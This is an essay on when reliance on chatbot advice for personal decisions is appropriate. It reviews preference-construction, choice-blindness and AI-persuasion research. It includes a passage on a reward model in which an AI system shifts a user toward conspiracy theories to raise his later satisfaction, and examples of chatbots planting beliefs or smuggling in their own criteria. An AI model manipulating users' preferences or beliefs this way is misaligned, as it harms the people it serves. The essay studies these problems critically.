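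Suppose Mara has always cared about both family and work but has never had to choose between them. Before she opens the chatbot, a researcher asks her what percentage weight she gives each, and she gives family 50%. If she came up with that number on the spot, after a page of questions about her father, she might have said 30% after a page about her training instead. At 30%, going would have scored higher than staying, so the researcher's judgment of her reliance on the chatbot would depend on the order of the questions.

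### Choices that contradict prices

The best-known early evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of bets with roughly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

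Someone who prefers the safer of two bets should ask a higher price to sell it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Carelessness would also have led students to choose the riskier bet and ask more for the safer one many times, but 83% never did. The students reported equally strong preferences whether their prices contradicted their choices or matched them.

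Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the riskier bet. When they choose, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

The reversals also occurred with real money. Fourteen men made every choice and set every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six reversed at every opportunity, and five reversed sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

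The experimenters tried to talk 11 of the 14 men out of their inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter showed how to exploit them. Someone could sell a man the riskier bet at his own high price, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, buy that back at his own lower price, and start again. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected how they felt.

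These men did have preferences, such as for winning more money over winning less. But they seem to have lacked a single ranking of the two bets that stayed the same however they were asked. Mara could be in the same position if she says she would rather stay when asked to choose, but names a fairly modest salary when asked what it would take for her to leave.

### Arbitrary first answers, orderly later ones

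Consistent answers don't prove that a preference existed beforehand. For *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one.

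Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cheaper trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The researchers conclude that the students knew how similar products ranked but not how much they valued each one.

The students might have known little about keyboards, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant noise that people could sample first. They asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. When participants then named their own price, the first group wanted about 40 cents on average and the second about 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

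Another of their experiments is relevant to conversations because it used several starting figures in a row. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, each for a different noise, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse order. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three figures, but the group that started at 90 cents still wanted 63 cents on average, compared with 45 for the group that started at 10, so the first figure mattered more than the latest one.

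Ariely and colleagues suggest that people treat their first answer as a precedent and keep later ones in line with it. Someone who sees only the later answers could easily mistake this consistency for a settled preference. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further, arguing that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad for them even after sampling it.

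Later attempts to repeat the anchoring results have found weaker effects. The economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. In 2014, Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original. Even in the original experiments, the starting figure made no detectable difference to how participants ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

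### Defending answers they never gave

Choosing between gambles or keyboards is very different from deciding what Mara owes her father. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have studied choices closer to hers using a method called choice blindness, in which they secretly switch a person's answer and see whether the person notices. In the first experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to hand them the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants pointed out only 13% of the switches, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had actually rejected.

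Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. A concealed strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had rated "ought to be forbidden" appeared to have given the same rating to "ought to be permitted". The experimenter asked participants to read their answers aloud and explain them.

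Participants either corrected a reversal or said afterwards that it had felt wrong in 47% of cases. About 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The average undetected reversal moved their rating 4.4 points on the scale, so they had generally held clear views on these statements. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but nearly a third of reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale still went unnoticed.

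In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers on campaign issues shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, so that supporters of the left-wing coalition appeared to favour the right, and vice versa. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Afterwards, 10% of the altered group switched their voting intention to the other side and another 19% became undecided, while intentions in a control group hardly changed. About half of those who resisted said they had ignored the result because of their ideology or how they had voted before.

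Some of these changes last at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered participants' answers to questions about Swedish education and environmental policy. Half of the 140 participants only confirmed the altered answers, and the other half also explained them. Both groups' attitudes still leaned towards the altered answers a week later, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. The researchers found the same in a second experiment with 232 people.

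### Whether people really fail to notice

Many participants may have noticed the switch and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tests this with 41 people, who chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer screen and sometimes had to explain a choice they hadn't made. They objected to 56% of the switches at the time. But when they later looked through all the pairs, they picked out 84% of the switched ones, and all 41 said they had noticed some. Their pupils also widened at switched pictures, even when they didn't object. Most of those who never objected said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment.

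Social pressure may also matter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. However, *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports that people still accepted some switched choices after the researchers told them to look for false feedback.

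The early reports probably overstated how blind people are to their own choices. But polite silence explains the Swedish political results less well, because Strandberg and colleagues' participants had little reason to keep pretending on a new questionnaire a week later. More likely, some participants noticed nothing, while others were puzzled, assumed they had made a mistake, and talked themselves into the new answer.

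It is uncertain how far this effect extends to firm commitments. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the Swedish election study before a polarised vote in Argentina. People in the street did not notice 60% of the altered answers, but none of those who supported a candidate changed their voting intention. In an online version that 3,106 people finished, 5% changed their vote after false feedback and 3.9% did so without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were also less confident in the altered answers they did not correct. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily.

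The evidence that people construct preferences while choosing is therefore strongest for prices, gambles and other judgements they rarely make. It is fairly good for opinions on particular moral and political issues, even some that people state firmly, and weak for loyalties they have acted on for years. According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), researchers commonly hold a similar middle position, that people construct preferences mainly when a kind of choice is new to them. Mara's love for her father is long-standing, but deciding whether to leave him in someone else's care is probably new to her.

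### What stays stable for years

Broad values change slowly. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues measured the values of 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. People who rated a value higher than their peers did tended to do so again four years later. The correlation averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed rank. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that such values were nearly as stable over three years as personality traits, which psychologists consider among the most lasting differences between people.

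*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites an Australian study in which people's ratings of their values two years apart correlated at only 0.26 for power and 0.58 for self-direction. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that people's values kept changing until late adulthood in a Dutch panel of 10,860 adults that ran from 2008 to 2019. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists marriage, parenthood and retirement among the possible causes of change, and moving abroad away from a sick parent might well be another.

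A high correlation means that people who start out caring more about family than their peers usually still do years later. It doesn't show that Mara's own priorities stayed the same, because she could keep her place among her peers for eight years while the balance between family and work shifted for all of them. It also doesn't show how her values apply to a particular case. She may have valued family all her life without ever settling how much an evening with her father is worth compared with a ward of her own.

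### How a chatbot could help make the preference

A chatbot that asks Mara about her values before advising her may shape what she wants as well as collect information about it. It could reasonably begin by asking what she would regret never having tried or what her father's days are like. If people treat their first answer as a precedent, she may keep her later answers consistent with her answer to whichever question came first.

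The order and form of the options could matter too. If the chatbot lists pay, training and distance side by side, Mara can compare them directly, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did when they chose. If it asks how much extra pay would make up for being away, she has to put a value in euros on time with her father, and she may start from the salary on offer and adjust too little.

The summary is probably the riskiest step. Suppose the chatbot guesses from a few paragraphs, writes, "It sounds as though growth matters most to you," and asks Mara to say more. She may correct the guess, but she may also accept it and start explaining why it is true, as Strandberg and colleagues' participants did before the larger of their lasting shifts. Those participants believed they had given the answer themselves, though, while Mara knows the summary came from the chatbot, which should make it easier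 to reject.

Experiments with language models support part of this account. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An AI writing assistant that favoured one side influenced what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on issues such as the death penalty, even when people were warned about the bias. In a study published in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models, and the conversations shifted many participants' stated views.

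Hackenburg's models gave people arguments and factual claims, so some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. The writing experiments are closer to preference construction, because the assistant mostly offered people words to use as their own. But all of these studies concern public issues. To test whether the effect extends to personal values, a researcher could have a chatbot interview people facing a decision, then show a random half an accurate summary of their priorities and the other half a summary with the top two swapped. If the second group's priorities and choices still leaned towards the swapped version two weeks later, the summary would have helped form their preferences.

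### Three ways to repair the standard

One fix is to count only stable values. A researcher would ignore Mara's percentages and ask whether her decision conflicts with anything she has cared about for years. This test would flag an adviser that persuaded her to stop speaking to her father. But people can reconcile most serious options with most broad values. She could go to pay for his care or stay to provide it, and both decisions would pass the test.

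Researchers should take the better-known precaution of asking about preferences before giving the advice, so that the advice doesn't affect the answers, but the questions themselves can still affect them. Checking that Mara gives the same percentages twice doesn't help much, because she may only be remembering her first answer. If there is a record of her past choices, such as turning down earlier posts to stay near home, it is better evidence than either set of percentages.

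The most promising of the three is to *require the same result under several framings*. A researcher could ask Mara to choose directly, to name the salary that would make her go, and to say which option she would regret more, asking each question a week or two apart so that she is less likely to copy her earlier answers. If all three answers favour staying, the researcher can say with some confidence that going didn't fit her values. If they disagree, the researcher can't use this standard to judge whether it did.

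This test would give sensible results for the earlier experiments. The students ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever number they started with, but the price they put on the keyboard changed with that number. Many of the gamblers' rankings would fail, since choice and price disagreed for 46% of the pairs in the first experiment. But value consistency might give no answer for the choices that people bring to a chatbot because they are torn. Somebody also has to decide which framings count, since a sufficiently slanted question can probably change almost any preference.

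### Looking for the preference underneath

Many economists would rather correct the answers than discard them. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full information, complete attention and no mistakes in reasoning, and treat that as the person's true preference. In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach, which they call *preference purification*. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Removing the faults would then reveal consistent preferences, but nobody has explained what mental process would have produced them.

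Their main point is that context can affect what people want without causing any error. Someone in a cafeteria may want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. A person who reasoned flawlessly could too, because the change involves no mistake in logic or false belief. Economists who call one arrangement of the counter neutral are therefore choosing the person's preference rather than discovering it.

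Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews contain examples of both kinds. One man defended his price by noting that it was less than half the possible winnings. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was much less than half, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds. Correcting that error would improve his answer. Another man said his idea of what a bet was worth changed when he had nothing to compare it with. It is hard to say which of his two views was mistaken.

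Purification is still useful when a preference rests on errors. If Mara prefers to go because she is mistaken about a visa rule, the preference she would have without that mistake is a better guide. But she could want to stay after a conversation that starts with her father and want to go after one that starts with her career, even if she believed only true things and reasoned well in both. Removing errors would then still leave two conflicting preferences.

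### When an AI system changes what its user wants

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people want, face the same difficulty when deciding what to train a system to achieve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that standard methods assume fixed preferences. In their model, each AI action can change both the world and the person's state of mind, and the person scores actions differently in different states of mind. If no course of action is best by all the scorings the person could come to have, somebody has to choose which scoring counts.

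In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first time scores −100 by his own preferences. But seeing them makes him like conspiracy theories, so each later time scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore change his preferences if it plans at least three steps ahead.

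Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Applied to Mara, they come out as follows.

| Approach | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Excuses any influence that she later approves of |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | Holds her to views she might outgrow |
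| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the chatbot | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained | Those at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May allow the chatbot to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Those she has now, one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
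| Unambiguous | All those she could come to have | May allow the chatbot to do almost nothing |

Value consistency is close to the initial approach, and judging by later approval is close to the final one. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that the initial approach can go wrong even when the initial preference is sincere. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An assistant that serves only his initial preference would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

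Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the unambiguous approach, allows the AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. For Mara, this rules out a push towards going, which is a loss by her earlier weights. But suppose the chatbot suggests asking the hospital for alternate months at home, and she scores that option 7 for family, 8 for work and 7 for money. It totals 7.3 by her earlier weights and 7.5 by her later ones, compared with 7.0 and 6.2 for staying. A chatbot that looked for options like this wouldn't need to know which set of weights to use. Often there will be no such option, and they find that their rule then sometimes permits only doing nothing.

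They doubt that any definition of the best outcome will work when preferences change, but they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

### Judging how the preference formed

The remaining option is to judge how the new preference formed rather than look for an earlier one. If Mara worked out what she wanted during the conversation, a researcher could ask whether she had accurate facts, heard the best case for each option, and had a real chance to reject the chatbot's summary of her. This approach suits constructed preferences because it doesn't treat construction as a fault, and people also form preferences in good conversations with friends.

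If we judge advice by how Mara reaches her decision, two equally good conversations could lead her to opposite decisions, and both would pass. That seems acceptable if her values didn't settle the question. It is less acceptable if one of the decisions goes against something she has cared about all her life, so it makes sense to rule out decisions that conflict with her stable values and judge the rest by how she reached them.

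A researcher would also need to be careful about judging Mara's decision process by whether she can explain her decision in her own words. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, the people whose attitudes moved furthest were those who explained answers they had never given.

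## Whether the person still did the deliberating

Mara may have had no settled preference about the post before she opened the chatbot, but she could still reason about it well or badly. Under the standard of preserved deliberation, her reliance was appropriate if she still weighed the matter and judged it herself, whatever she decided. A researcher applying this standard looks at how she got from the advice to the decision.

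"Weighing and judging" is too vague to check, but five conditions cover most of it: Mara formed a provisional view before reading the advice, considered reasons on more than one side, can give a reason for her decision other than "the chatbot said so", would have rejected bad advice, and can still make such decisions without help.

### Two routes to the same decision

Two versions of Mara could receive the same recommendation to go and both take the post. Before she asks, careful Mara writes down that she leans towards staying because her father sleeps badly when she is away. She reads the chatbot's argument about paying for a carer, asks for the best case against it, and talks to her father's doctor about his sleep. Hasty Mara types her question at the end of a shift, reads the recommendation, feels relieved and accepts the offer before bed.

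| Condition | Careful Mara | Hasty Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Formed a provisional view first | Wrote down which way she leaned and why | Leaned towards staying but never asked herself why |
| Considered more than one side | Compared a carer's help with her father's bad nights | Read only the case for going |
| Can give her own reason | "A night carer can do what I do for him, and I want to run a ward" | "It made sense when I read it" |
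| Would have rejected bad advice | Ignored a claim that her father wouldn't mind | Would probably have believed the same claim |
| Can still decide unaided | Later settles a quarrel with her sister herself | Asks the chatbot about the quarrel, then about each reply |

Both of them relied on the chatbot and asked it for a verdict. Careful Mara's question therefore counts as oracle use, although she judged the matter herself. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the benefit of consulting an oracle comes from working out what to ask and examining one's own reaction to the answer. Asking for a verdict is a sign, but not proof, that someone is handing over a decision.

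A provisional view is easy to record and gives Mara something to test the advice against. But writing it down could also make her less likely to change it, since people tend to keep later answers consistent with their first. Noting what draws her to each option would commit her less than writing down a percentage, and even someone who is completely torn could do it.

The choice blindness experiments suggest that asking Mara to explain her decision is a weak test of whether the reason is hers. A better test is to change the case and ask, for example, whether she would still go if the hospital turned the post into a desk job. Careful Mara could answer from the reason she already has, while hasty Mara would have to ask the AI again.

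A researcher could test Mara by showing her eight arguments about a stranger's similar problem, since giving her bad advice about her own father would be unethical. Four of the arguments would contain a planted flaw, such as an invented rule or a confident claim about the feelings of someone who isn't there. Mara fails if she accepts all eight or rejects all eight, because rejecting everything avoids bad advice only by ignoring all advice. The flaws have to be mistakes whichever decision is right, so that the researcher can score her answers without knowing the right decision.

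### When the chatbot settles what the question means

Suppose Mara also asks whether it would be selfish to go. "Selfish" could mean putting her own interests first at all, or doing so with no regard for the cost to her father. Even with the second meaning, people could disagree about how much regard is enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines *ambiguity collapse* as a language model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what they mean. The definition covers terms with blurred boundaries as well as terms with competing meanings.

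If the chatbot replies that going wouldn't be selfish because Mara would be paying for good care, it has picked the second meaning and decided how much is enough. She might then weigh carefully whether the care is good without noticing that she could have understood the question differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this loss of reflection *deliberative closure*. They call it *normative smuggling* when a model's criteria replace the user's and the result looks like a neutral finding.

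An example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen illustrates the first problem. Applicants to American law schools used to read about each school's mission and visit campuses, and in doing so worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Once a single ranking dominated, applicants could find the "best" school without asking what "best" meant to them.

Friends also settle the meaning of words for each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think chatbots differ because one system's tendencies affect a huge number of people, and because users often treat a polished answer as final, whereas a friend's answer is "perhaps" more likely to start a discussion. Courts and other institutions settle meanings too, but people can usually trace and contest the reasoning. The contrast with friends matters most for Mara and most needs evidence, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't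 measure how often people stop thinking after a chatbot has settled a term.

They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. Mara, for example, would find it tiresome if the chatbot asked what she meant by "good pay". For contested terms, they suggest showing several interpretations side by side. They describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ. Mara could do something similar by asking whether leaving would be selfish, then whether it would be unfair to her father, then whether it would break a duty. If the answers differ, she still has to decide which question matters to her.

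### When a belief outlasts the conversation

A person can also come away with beliefs they never asked about. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants help wording a message to their partner. The chatbot drafts the message but also suggests that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and makes later decisions about the relationship based on that belief.

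Guingrich and colleagues define *belief offloading* as using an outside resource, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. It is a special case of cognitive offloading, such as saving passwords on a computer instead of remembering them, but people act on their beliefs and have to answer for them. They set three conditions for it:

- *Dependence*: the AI's output helped cause the person to adopt the belief.
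- *Commitment*: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- *Sustained conformity*: the belief goes on guiding them later and in other situations.

Suppose the chatbot remarks that Mara's father may be using his illness to keep her close. She is short with him on the phone that evening, and a month later she hears every request for help as manipulation. Guingrich and colleagues think of beliefs as a network in which changing a central belief can change many connected ones. Mara's beliefs about her father's motives are much more central than her opinion of one job offer, so a passing remark about him could do more damage than a bad recommendation about the job.

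They also point out that people can depend on a chatbot for a belief while feeling that they reached it on their own. Mara's sense that she made up her own mind is therefore poor evidence that she did.

The three conditions are too broad, because learning also meets them. If the chatbot gives careful Mara a good argument, and she acts on it and still accepts it a year later, she has satisfied all three. Guingrich and colleagues come closer to identifying the worry by contrasting offloading with *delegation*, in which someone has an AI do the research but keeps the final judgement. Their example of offloading is endorsing a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. A person who does this has no reason of their own to give, and a researcher could detect that by changing the details of the case. Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish *assisted* offloading, where the user questions and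 refines what the AI offers, from *automated* offloading, where the user adopts a finished conclusion. Careful Mara's reliance was at most assisted, and hasty Mara's was close to automated.

### Losing the ability to decide

Making hundreds of hasty decisions might make someone worse at deciding, though a single one is unlikely to. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, compares moral skills to those of machinists and artisans, whose practical knowledge lost much of its economic value when factories automated their work. She argues that digital technologies could similarly cause *moral deskilling*, and that this matters because people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She thinks technology could also help people regain or extend their moral skills, but she argues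 that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this.

The argument depends on the idea that people's habits shape their character. According to Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*, Vallor works in a tradition that holds this view, and she is interested in new technologies because they change people's habits. Hasty Mara practises asking the AI, while careful Mara practises noticing who a decision affects and imagining how they will take it.

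Other skills do seem to fade when people stop using them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study in which heavy users of satellite navigation had weaker spatial memory when they navigated without it. But someone who uses navigation on every trip gets almost no practice, while Mara makes moral judgements without a chatbot throughout each shift, for example when she decides which patient to see first or whether to report a colleague's mistake. An adult with a job like hers is at less risk than a teenager who has asked a chatbot about every quarrel with friends and may never develop the skill.

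Nobody has settled how large the effect is. The *TWCF Project Description* from Humanising Machine Intelligence, a research group at the Australian National University, treats it as an open question whether "moral automation" reduces moral skill. The question is hard to study because showing that someone's moral judgement has got worse seems to require knowing which judgements are correct. Researchers could instead test narrower abilities by checking how many of the affected people someone mentions, whether they treat similar cases alike, and whether they notice that an account gives only one side.

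Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticises Vallor for looking mainly at individuals. He argues that technological change is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do. If Mara's hospital closed its staff counselling service because nurses were using chatbots, even careful Mara would lose a source of help, though her judgement would be as good as before. Tests of individual users would not detect this loss.

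### Preferences formed on the spot, and terrible decisions

Unlike value consistency, preserved deliberation doesn't require Mara to have preferred either option beforehand. Careful Mara compared the two lives herself, though her wish to run a ward may have formed that same evening, while she was comparing them.

The drawback of this standard is that people can deliberate carefully and still decide terribly. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to cut off his daughter because she has married a woman. He meets every condition by starting with a provisional view, reading arguments on both sides, rejecting the weak ones, and explaining his decision in his own words, and he never speaks to her again.

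A defender of the standard could say that his decision was wrong but his reliance was not, since he did his own thinking and the blame is his. The distinction is fair, but it makes the standard less useful, because a company could show that all its users deliberated while many of them were ruining their lives. Careful deliberation can also start from a false belief, so a researcher has to check the facts separately.

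The standard can also rule out reliance that seems fine. Suppose a woman describes her partner's threats, the chatbot tells her to go to her sister's house tonight, and she goes without weighing anything. She fails most of the conditions, yet few people would say she relied on the advice badly. Preserved deliberation works best as a standard for decisions like Mara's, where there is time to think and more than one option is morally acceptable.

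### OpenAI's rule on personal decisions

OpenAI has adopted something close to this standard for ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that when someone asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI described the aim as "guiding—not deciding" and promised new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions soon.

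OpenAI then put a similar requirement in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under "Respect real-world ties", a section added in October 2025, the assistant should help users find their own way in the world rather than make decisions for them. The section has root-level authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the section in their summaries of the later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026.

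In one of the section's examples, a user who isn't sure they still like their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant tells the user that only they can decide and asks what was happening when their feelings began to change. In the reply it rejects, the assistant says yes and claims that asking the question shows the relationship is over.

These examples leave it unclear how much the rule forbids. In August, OpenAI ruled out giving an answer, but the later rule is about making decisions for people, and an adviser can offer an opinion without doing that. The rejected reply doesn't clarify the rule's scope, because drawing a firm conclusion from almost no information would be bad advice by any standard. OpenAI gives no example of an assistant that has heard a good deal about the relationship and offers a tentative view with reasons.

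The authority levels also have an odd result. By default, OpenAI wants its models to describe different perspectives on general moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a side, but users can change this. Mara could therefore ask for an argument that adults may leave a sick parent in paid care. But on a strict reading of the root-level rule, she couldn't get a verdict on whether to leave her own father, however clearly she asked.

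All of this describes what OpenAI intends, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. Anthropic's constitution instead permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Hasty Mara's reliance could meet that standard if she later approved of having let the chatbot decide.

### Deliberation for show, and deliberation without end

People can appear to deliberate without actually doing so. Mara might have already decided to go when she asks for five points on each side. She might ask only to feel responsible, and still remember the points well enough to recite them to her father. A company that scored conversations by whether users had seen both sides would count this as a success.

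One way to tell the difference is to ask her beforehand what would change her mind. She might say she would stay if her father's doctor advised against a new carer. If she then leaves without calling the doctor, her deliberation was probably for show. The test with the stranger's problem would also help, because someone who only collects arguments may not notice which ones are flawed.

Mara could also deliberate for too long. Cheng and colleagues warn that chatbots will keep discussing questions nobody can resolve, such as whether a partner's intentions are good, and that this may encourage rumination. A person can replay a painful situation from every angle without accepting it or doing anything about it. The five conditions set a minimum that careful Mara could reach in an evening or two, and deliberating beyond it isn't always better. If she asks the same question for the tenth night with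 no new information, a good adviser would point this out and perhaps suggest that she make a decision or get some sleep.

### People who want someone else to decide

Many people who ask for a verdict know what they are doing. Cheng and colleagues note that oracles have long helped people share the burden of deciding and then act. After months of night shifts and caring for her father, Mara might reasonably want one less thing to work out, and telling her that only she can decide would give her more to do.

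She can hand over much of the work without giving up the judgement. The chatbot could compare the contracts, look up care costs and draft her letter to the hospital while she decided what mattered. She could even let it pick, provided she had first decided that both options were acceptable, because by then she would have done most of the deliberating. Ruth Chang would say that she had drifted into the choice instead of committing to it, but people are entitled to drift sometimes.

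She will still have to explain the decision to her father, though. If she wants relief from that conversation, a verdict will only postpone it.

### Whether withholding a view is paternalistic

If a friend had a firm opinion about Mara's plans but refused to share it for the good of her reasoning, the friend would be treating her rather like a child. She is an adult who asked a direct question, and she can disagree with the answer. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, likewise advises an AI that disagrees with a user to "State your view, give your reason, and move on", and then usually to help with whatever the user chooses.

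A chatbot can give its view and still meet the standard of preserved deliberation, since the user can judge the recommendation for herself, as Careful Mara did. The chatbot could also ask for the user's own view first, which would meet the first condition without withholding anything from her. This seems better than always refusing to give a view, particularly when someone describes danger and needs a plain answer.

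Mara loses more when a chatbot withholds its view if that view is stable. If the chatbot would recommend staying nearly every time it was asked, she misses something she might have wanted to know. If its recommendation would change from one time to the next, she would learn more from the arguments on each side than from the recommendation.

### Questions that steer

A chatbot can steer a user's decision even when it refuses to give a verdict. In the reply that OpenAI approves of, the assistant asks the user to think back to when things started to change and what felt different, which directs their attention to what has gone wrong. If it had asked what they would miss, they would have thought about other things and might have decided differently. OpenAI prohibits steering through selective emphasis, but that rule is about assistants that pursue an agenda of their own, and a question can steer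 someone even when the assistant has no agenda.

Human advisers have the same problem, and no set of questions is perfectly neutral. A chatbot could reduce the problem by asking questions in pairs, such as what the user would miss and what they would be glad to leave behind, or by first asking what they have already been thinking about. Researchers could measure the remaining influence by randomly varying the opening question and comparing what people decide. If many more people break up after being asked what changed than after being asked what they would miss, the choice of question influenced some of their decisions.

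It would also help to check whether a person's final reasons include any the chatbot never raised. Careful Mara, for example, had written about her father's bad nights before she typed her first message.

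## Experiments with moral dilemmas

Researchers can measure how much a chatbot's advice affects moral judgements without knowing which judgements are correct. They randomly assign people to one of two groups, give the groups opposite advice, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference must be due to the advice. Most of these experiments use invented dilemmas, so that everyone faces the same choice.

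### Opposite advice about a runaway trolley

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked repeatedly in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, rewording the question and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind.

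A week later, they recruited 1,851 people in the United States for an experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* case, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the *bridge* case, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Each participant read one case and one of the six answers, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 24 combinations of case, answer and stated source.

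The advice changed people's judgements in both cases, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. The researchers give the bridge percentages in a later paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025). When ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% when it argued against. When the same answers were attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

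Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. The results in the switch case fit that conclusion. In the bridge case, however, the gap between the two groups was 38 points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when it was attributed to a moral adviser, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Knowing that the adviser is a chatbot may therefore weaken the advice's influence somewhat, but it clearly doesn't remove that influence.

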